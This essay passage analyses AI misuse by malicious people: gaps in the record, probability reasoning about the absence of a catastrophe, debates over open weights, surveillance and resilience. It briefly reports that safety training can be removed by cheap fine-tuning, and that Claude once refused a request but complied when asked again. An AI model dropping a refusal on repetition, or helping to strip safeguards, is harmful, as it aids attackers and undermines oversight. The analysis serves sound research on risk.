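Hackers often seem to care more about how capable a model is than whether it is unrestricted. Many steal other customers' access keys, which means someone else pays for the computing power and the attack looks like the work of the key's owner. Although altered open-weight models can be downloaded, one Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to try to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The criminal, who had earlier demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a victim, never got access.

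Makers of child sexual abuse images are the clear exception. Companies try hard to block this material and may report users to the police, while a fairly small image model running at home is good enough to make it. People will probably alter models for other crimes more often as open-weight models catch up with closed ones, because they will lose less capability by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. The first open-weight models close to the best closed ones at hacking appeared only in the second half of 2026, too recently to have been used in most of these cases.

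The intentions in this record are old, and so are most of the crimes, but AI has changed who can commit them and on what scale. One person can now build a national surveillance system, run several break-ins at once, or produce sexual pictures of anyone whose photograph is online.

### What the record leaves out

Companies can see only their own users. Anthropic says the cases it reports are the most notable and novel it has found, and aren't typical. Martin points out that its September report gives no broader figures on how much misuse the company detects. The 832 accounts are only some of those it banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify what the users did. Counting cases in these reports therefore can't show how common each motive is, or what share of all users cause harm.

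Anthropic also had reasons to publish the report. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and a report about stopping spies makes a company look vigilant. But Anthropic also admitted in the report that Claude had helped some Chinese security officials over many sessions without any intervention, and that in another case Claude refused a request but gave in when the user asked again.

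A person running an altered model on a private computer leaves no record with any provider. Police may find the model if they seize the computer, but only after they suspect its owner of something. Victims of fraud and hacking seldom learn whether AI was involved. The known cases therefore include too many striking ones, which makes misuse look more dramatic than it usually is, and far too few private ones, which makes it look rarer. There is no good reason to think these biases cancel out.

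### What the lack of a catastrophe shows

A catastrophe would almost certainly be recorded, although investigators might not discover that AI had played a part. So the absence of one from the record is evidence, but how much depends on how long capable models have existed and what one believed beforehand.

Suppose someone considers two views equally likely. On the first, capable AI brings a 20% chance of a catastrophic attack each year. On the second, the chance is 1%. A year without an attack has an 80% probability on the first view and 99% on the second, so it shifts belief towards the second. After t years without an attack:

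P(first view) = 0.8^t / (0.8^t + 0.99^t)

| Time without an attack | Probability of the first view | Chance of an attack in the next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 50% | 10.5% |
| 4 months | 48% | 10.2% |
| 1 year | 45% | 9.5% |
| 5 years | 26% | 5.9% |
| 10 years | 11% | 3.0% |

The figures of 20% and 1% are invented, but the slow start is typical of risks this size. The result also depends on the starting date. The models of 2023 gave little help with planning a biological attack, so their harmlessness is almost no evidence about the models of 2026. Counting four years without a catastrophe, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, therefore overstates the evidence. For hacking, the relevant period is the time the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has been available, which was less than four months by early December 2026. For help with laboratory work, it is perhaps a year or somewhat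 longer.

The time attackers need to prepare further shortens the period that can serve as evidence. If an attack takes a year to prepare, nobody who started when a capable model appeared would be ready in the first year, so a quiet first year would not be evidence that attacks are unlikely. Broekaert and Clarke write that terrorists typically begin with clumsy experiments when they adopt a technology, then refine their methods, and only later does effective use rise sharply. A record from the experimental phase will tend to look reassuring. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet who wrote that people take the largest river they have seen for the largest there is.

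People who predicted an immediate disaster should change their minds much more than people who estimated a risk of a few per cent a year. Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% chance of a catastrophic attack within four months of a model's release, another gave 1%, and an observer trusted them equally. After four months without such an attack, the observer should put only about 9% on the first forecaster being right. The record so far is strong evidence against the idea that large numbers of people were waiting for a capable model so that they could attack at once, but it should barely change an estimate of a few per cent a year.

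Failed attempts would be better evidence of how many people are trying than the absence of a success. If one attempt in ten succeeds, an average of nine failures will come before the first success, and some of those should surface as arrests, accidents or banned accounts. WDBO reports that someone asked Claude for help making a virus more harmful, which may be an early sign of such an attempt, or may have been a researcher's question or a test of the safeguards. There is no public case of anyone getting far with an AI-assisted attempt to spread a disease. This is weak evidence that few people are trying, though police and intelligence services may be keeping some cases secret.

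## How the argument is used in debates about catastrophe

The lack of a catastrophe so far rules out very little, so people who all expect somebody to misuse AI still disagree about what that implies. Some conclude that the risk of a catastrophe this century is high. Others conclude that aligning AI won't make it safe, that developers should keep the weights of the most capable models private, or that society needs more surveillance or stronger defences. Each conclusion depends on premises beyond the expectation of misuse, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

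### Ord's estimate and Thorstad's objection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years or so. He put the chance for natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, so he attributes nearly all the existential risk from pandemics to human activity. The 1 in 30 estimate includes laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes as well as terrorism.

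Ord relies on the argument from large numbers when he discusses terrorism. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, quotes an interview in which Ord said that as biotechnology becomes easier to use, the pool of people that might include someone who wants to kill everyone becomes "thousands or millions of times larger". If one person in a million wants to kill everyone, a pool of ten million almost certainly contains at least one such person.

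Beyond that point, a larger pool adds little. The risk depends instead on whether a technique that could end civilisation will exist, whether the person could make it work, and whether defences would fail. Thorstad objects that Ord gives almost no argument about any of this. Ord asks what will happen when the people able to create a global pandemic include a group like Aum Shinrikyo, but he doesn't show that biotechnology will give such a group the means to cause an existential catastrophe. (Thorstad also denies that Aum wanted one.)

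Ord and Thorstad also draw different conclusions from the history of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ord stresses its size. At its height, it employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories. Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even a battle. He also cites a thousand-page report, commissioned by the US government, on research that makes viruses more dangerous. The worst outcome it modelled was 80 million deaths, which is about 1% of the world's population and far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation.

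A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Thorstad's post also appeared, replied that biology may be much more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody can have data from 2085. Evidence from the Soviet programme is limited in the same way, because the programme had only the science of its time. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it's no reason to believe 1 in 30 rather than, say, 1 in 3,000. Another commenter pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so the net effect of progress isn't obvious.

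The historical record can't show whether Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk over a century is right. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 3,000 a year. Even if the risk had been that high for the last fifty years, there would have been a 98% chance of no catastrophe. Thorstad seems right that little evidence supports Ord's estimate, but the true risk could still be too large to ignore.

Recent trials of AI in biology suggest that AI will let more people use techniques that experts already have, which enlarges the pool of people Ord describes. The trials don't show whether anyone, expert or novice, could create a disease that ends civilisation.

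### Estimating what has never happened

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to estimate such risks without relying only on the past. They start from a simple insurance model in which disasters arrive at random, at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size:

Expected loss per year = average number of events per year × average loss per event

In the simplest form of the "Lucretius problem", an analyst who uses only historical data in this formula will give any disaster that has never happened a rate of zero. The expected loss is then also zero, however bad the disaster would be.

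One proposal is to have one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophes while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and costly each would be. The teams repeat the process so that fewer possible disasters remain unimagined. US insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind.

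Because the teams are separate, the people who write a frightening scenario don't also decide how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to temper excessive pessimism as well as complacency, presumably because a scenario is easier to criticize when every step is spelled out. Ord would have to break his 1 in 30 estimate into scenarios, and Thorstad would have to say which steps he thinks are improbable.

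But insurers know what Atlanta's buildings are worth and roughly what a bomb does to them. Nobody knows as much about a disease designed with AI, so the underwriters would still be guessing, though others could at least check their guesses. Some events will also be missing from every scenario. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react.

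### Obedient AI and malicious users

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much of the danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI) will remain even after researchers learn to align it, though many people hope otherwise. He imagines a doomsday cultist asking such a system to design a deadly virus and help release it. A well-aligned system would refuse, but plenty of people will want systems with fewer limits. Armed forces are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds dangerous facts, and many open-source developers won't either. On this view, the most important factor is how much destructive power the technology confers, regardless of whether a person or a machine uses it.

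The LessWrong post *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that any method that could reliably point an AI at universal flourishing could also point it at "anything whatsoever". This is true of alignment in the narrow sense of making a system do what its controller wants. A system aligned with broader human values would refuse to help the cultist, but it would not stop the cultist from using other systems. The argument therefore also requires that several parties will have very powerful AI and that one of them could do enormous damage before the others could stop it.

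Nielsen compares building an aligned AI to trying to prevent fires by making matches "safe". Societies deal with fire mostly by changing what surrounds the match, with fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes. The United States spent more than $300 billion on this in 2014, or over $900 per resident.

He also shows why honest people might remove a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As a result, the model is very bad at generating viruses that infect people. But companies working on gene therapy need viruses that can enter human cells, so they have a good commercial reason to train the model on the viruses that were left out.

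People who worry mainly about misalignment can accept all this and still think their own problem is just as urgent. An AI that could help one person kill billions could probably also do terrible damage in pursuit of its own aims. Let m be the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, and u the chance of one from misuse if misalignment doesn't cause one first. Then:

P(catastrophe) = m + (1 − m) × u

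If misalignment and misuse each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 19%. Either perfect alignment or preventing all misuse would cut it to 10%. If the chance from misalignment is instead 50%, the total is 55%, and preventing all misuse would only reduce it to 50%. Malicious users show that alignment isn't enough, but how much effort each problem deserves depends on these probabilities, which nobody knows.

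Nielsen largely agrees. In a postscript he compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary but not enough to win races. His more controversial claim is that alignment research may make the world less safe, because it speeds up AI development by making AI more useful and acceptable. His main example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots. ChatGPT's success helped start a race between companies.

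In the formula, if alignment research reduced m from 10% to 5% but raised u from 10% to 16%, the total would rise from 19% to about 20%, so the claim is coherent. But Nielsen doesn't estimate either effect, and the success of one product is weak evidence that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Aligned AI systems might also protect people from malicious ones. Nielsen doubts that this protection would be stable, because powerful systems will serve parties with conflicting aims unless one organisation dominates everyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong post *if we solve alignment do we die anyway* is less pessimistic and doubts that attackers have a large advantage in most fields, with biotechnology as the most likely exception.

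### Publishing powerful weights

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders announced that they would make their work available to everyone. Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined well-meaning people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and send instructions to every household. A bomb with a small mistake in it destroys one hemisphere, and within a week both are gone.

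Alexander was not very worried about malicious users. An interviewer had asked the founders whether open AI would empower "Dr. Evil", and Sam Altman had answered that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought humanity would be very lucky if anyone, even Dr. Evil, could control the first superintelligence. He worried more about "Dr. Amoral", a careless developer who downloads other people's research and switches on a system before anyone has made it safe. The essay is therefore an early case against openness, but it relies on the unilateralist's curse applied to misalignment rather than on the argument from misuse.

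The argument from misuse needs three premises. The first is that people can remove the safeguards from published weights, which tests have confirmed many times. The second is that the weights give attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and the third is that the weights help attackers more than defenders. Researchers working with the biologist Kevin Esvelt accepted all three for biology in 2023. They spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model to be more helpful about pandemic agents, and concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would give more people the ability to obtain such agents.

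Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses should spread freely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, much as states do with nuclear material, by tracking AI chips, guarding weights against theft and getting companies to block malicious users. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to a general-purpose model, since the same weights may help one person repair software and another spread a disease. How well a developer can separate those abilities depends on how well methods such as filtering the training data work.

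Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access is misdirected. If governments restrict open weights and offer nothing in their place, he expects people to turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips and foreign providers, where there is less oversight. American prosecutors have already broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. Gomes also notes that researchers removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

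Restrictions would also hurt poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, 30 of them with the specialised chips that AI needs, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. A country without those chips can still download a small model and adapt it to its own languages and laws.

The point about cost is good, but the evidence of displacement is weaker. Smuggling shows that well-funded buyers can get around controls. A lone person who wants to kill strangers can download a free model but probably can't run a smuggling operation, so a restriction might stop that person even if it didn't stop a state. When a customer alters a closed model, the provider can still inspect the copy.

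Gomes would prefer to put safeguards into the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Such chips could in principle detect an altered model on a private machine, which no safeguard in the weights can do. Gomes acknowledges that this would not affect the chips people already own, and he lists protecting civil liberties among the problems still to solve.

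*Beyond the Binary* takes a middle position, in which a developer makes a model more widely available as it shows that this is safe. It suggests treating the riskier models the way medical databases such as the UK Biobank treat sensitive data, by sharing them only with approved researchers. Others could experiment with a model in a closed environment without getting its weights. One dishonest or careless researcher could still leak a copy, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. *Beyond the Binary* also concedes that some future models may be too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. For the most dangerous models, the middle position may therefore be much the same as restriction.

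### Marginal risk

Much of the disagreement about a particular release is really about what to compare it with. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds to what was already possible:

Marginal risk = P(harm if the developer publishes) − P(harm if it doesn't)

If anyone can already download an equally capable model, the second term is almost as large as the first, so the difference is close to zero. If nothing similar is available, the difference may be almost as large as the first term. A complete calculation would also count the attacks that defenders prevent by using the model, which could make the difference negative.

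*Beyond the Binary* describes a case from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological and other weapons. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on general tests after an update that May. But general tests don't measure help with weapons, and Anthropic hadn't disclosed the tests behind its warning, so outsiders couldn't tell whether R1 was equally dangerous or whether publishing Opus 4 would have added to the risk.

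The risk a developer adds by publishing a model also depends on timing. Suppose that once models of some ability are freely available, there is a 0.4% chance each year that somebody uses one for a catastrophic attack. If a developer publishes such a model three months before a competitor would have, it adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and publishing the day after the competitor adds almost nothing. But if every developer held back for five years, the world would avoid a risk of about 2%.

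So every developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, even when the releases together make a large difference. This is a good reason both not to blame a single company for the whole risk and not to leave the decision to companies acting separately. A government that can influence every developer should use the 2% figure. If it can influence only its own developers, and foreign competitors will publish anyway, the smaller figure is closer to the risk it can prevent.

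### Watching everyone

Bostrom argues that a few people would not be deterred by any punishment. If a technology let any of them destroy a city with common materials, the police would have to stop them before they acted, so states would need to watch people closely enough to notice the preparations. This assumes that the preparations look different from ordinary behaviour and take long enough for somebody to intervene.

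Bostrom illustrates this with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, an official watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. At $140 per person, covering eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom puts the cost at less than 1% of world GDP and thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

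Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people, because plotters are so rare. Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, is plotting an attack, and that the system catches 99% of them and wrongly accuses only one innocent person in 10,000. It would catch 7,920 plotters and accuse 800,000 innocent people, about a hundred for each plotter caught. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few major cities, the public might well accept locking up innocent people at that ratio.

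The system would also miss 80 plotters. If each could destroy one city, at most 80 cities would be lost instead of 8,000, and civilisation might survive. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, 80 plotters would be nearly as bad as 8,000. Preventive policing against that kind of weapon would need something close to a world authority behind it, because every country would have to take part. Bostrom says that a country that refused in order to protect its citizens' privacy would endanger everyone else.

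The obvious objection is that such a system would be very useful to a dictator. Bostrom agrees that building it would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", even if it were left switched off. He replies that an attack might come with only hours or days of warning, which is far too little time to build the system, and that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. Technical safeguards could require several independent parties to approve any use of the data. He doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

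Past misuse supports the objection. The person who built a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service removed the step that required a warrant. Such safeguards last only as long as the people in charge want them, and those people may be the ones misusing AI. A small yearly chance of permanent dictatorship could easily outweigh a small yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and nobody has good estimates of either.

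Nielsen shares the worry about authoritarian rule but points out that nearly every successful safety system, from smoke detectors to nuclear inspections, includes some kind of surveillance. He is interested in methods that reveal only what safety requires. For example, a form of encryption could let a company check an order for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences without learning what the order contains.

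Watching materials also leads to far fewer false accusations than watching people. If a supplier screens a million orders a year and wrongly flags one in 10,000, its staff must investigate 100 orders. Bostrom himself recommends starting with limited measures like this, along with background checks in certain laboratories. He warns that they cover only some threats, and they would be useless against a weapon made from glass and batteries.

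### Resilience

Stronger defences might limit the damage without anyone having to identify the attacker first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. They consider AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), rather than treating it as something like a separate species.

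Their premise about slow change is also a problem for their remedy, because the hospitals, water companies and governments that have to build the defences are slow. Criminal gangs don't have to follow procurement rules, and Boko Haram seems to have adopted chatbots faster than many public services. But attackers who need materials, a laboratory or accomplices face delays too, so the premise is more reassuring about attacks with many physical steps than about hacking.

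Resilience has a big advantage over the other responses because it doesn't depend on knowing how many people want to cause harm. A hospital with good backups can recover from damage caused by a criminal, a misaligned AI system or a burst pipe. Better ventilation reduces the spread of both natural and engineered diseases. Even someone who accepts all of Thorstad's criticisms of Ord has reasons to want good backups and better ventilation.

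Things seem to be getting worse in at least one area, America's critical infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to this infrastructure, and that it is being adopted faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing.

### Whether defenders keep up

Altman's hope that many good AIs would contain a few bad ones assumes that defenders can use better AI to improve protection at least as fast as attackers can use it to attack. In software, a rough measure of this is how long a system stays exposed after somebody publishes a flaw. The example below uses invented figures for the days attackers need to build a working attack and the days the defender needs to install a repair.

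| Situation | Days to build an attack | Days to install a repair | Days exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side has AI | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Only attackers have AI | 1 | 60 | 59 |
| Both have AI, but the organisation is slow | 1 | 30 | 29 |
| Both have AI, and updates are automatic | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the defender works twice as fast as before but is exposed for almost as long. If an organisation takes a month to install a repair, having AI write that repair in an hour helps little.

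Hendrycks and colleagues think infrastructure is stuck in this position. A power or water company may leave known flaws unrepaired for years or decades because its systems can't stop running, depend on old software, or came from a supplier that has gone out of business. Programs that update often, such as the Chrome browser, are much better protected. An attacker also needs only one flaw that everyone else has missed. If defenders repair 990 of 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the attacker has a 65% chance of finding at least one.

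Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own code, and they sometimes get the strongest models months before the public does, as with Mythos Preview. If they use that time to remove whole classes of flaws, later attackers will find less to exploit. AI may well help defenders more than attackers when software is well maintained, though the outlook is worse for old infrastructure.

Attackers probably have the larger advantage in biology, since a disease can spread faster than people organise against it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many viruses still have no cure. Nielsen adds that AI may speed up the discovery of new threats, while protection against them often has to wait for institutions to change.

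The most useful defences against disease would therefore already be in place and work against any germ. Nielsen mentions a not entirely serious observation that high-security laboratory space costs about as much per square foot as property in San Francisco, very roughly $1,000. The comparison suggests that a rich society could afford to make ordinary buildings much safer if pandemics became common or severe enough. He thinks markets are unlikely to provide this protection by themselves. An airline loses customers when its planes crash, but a pandemic harms everyone, including people who never dealt with whoever made it possible.
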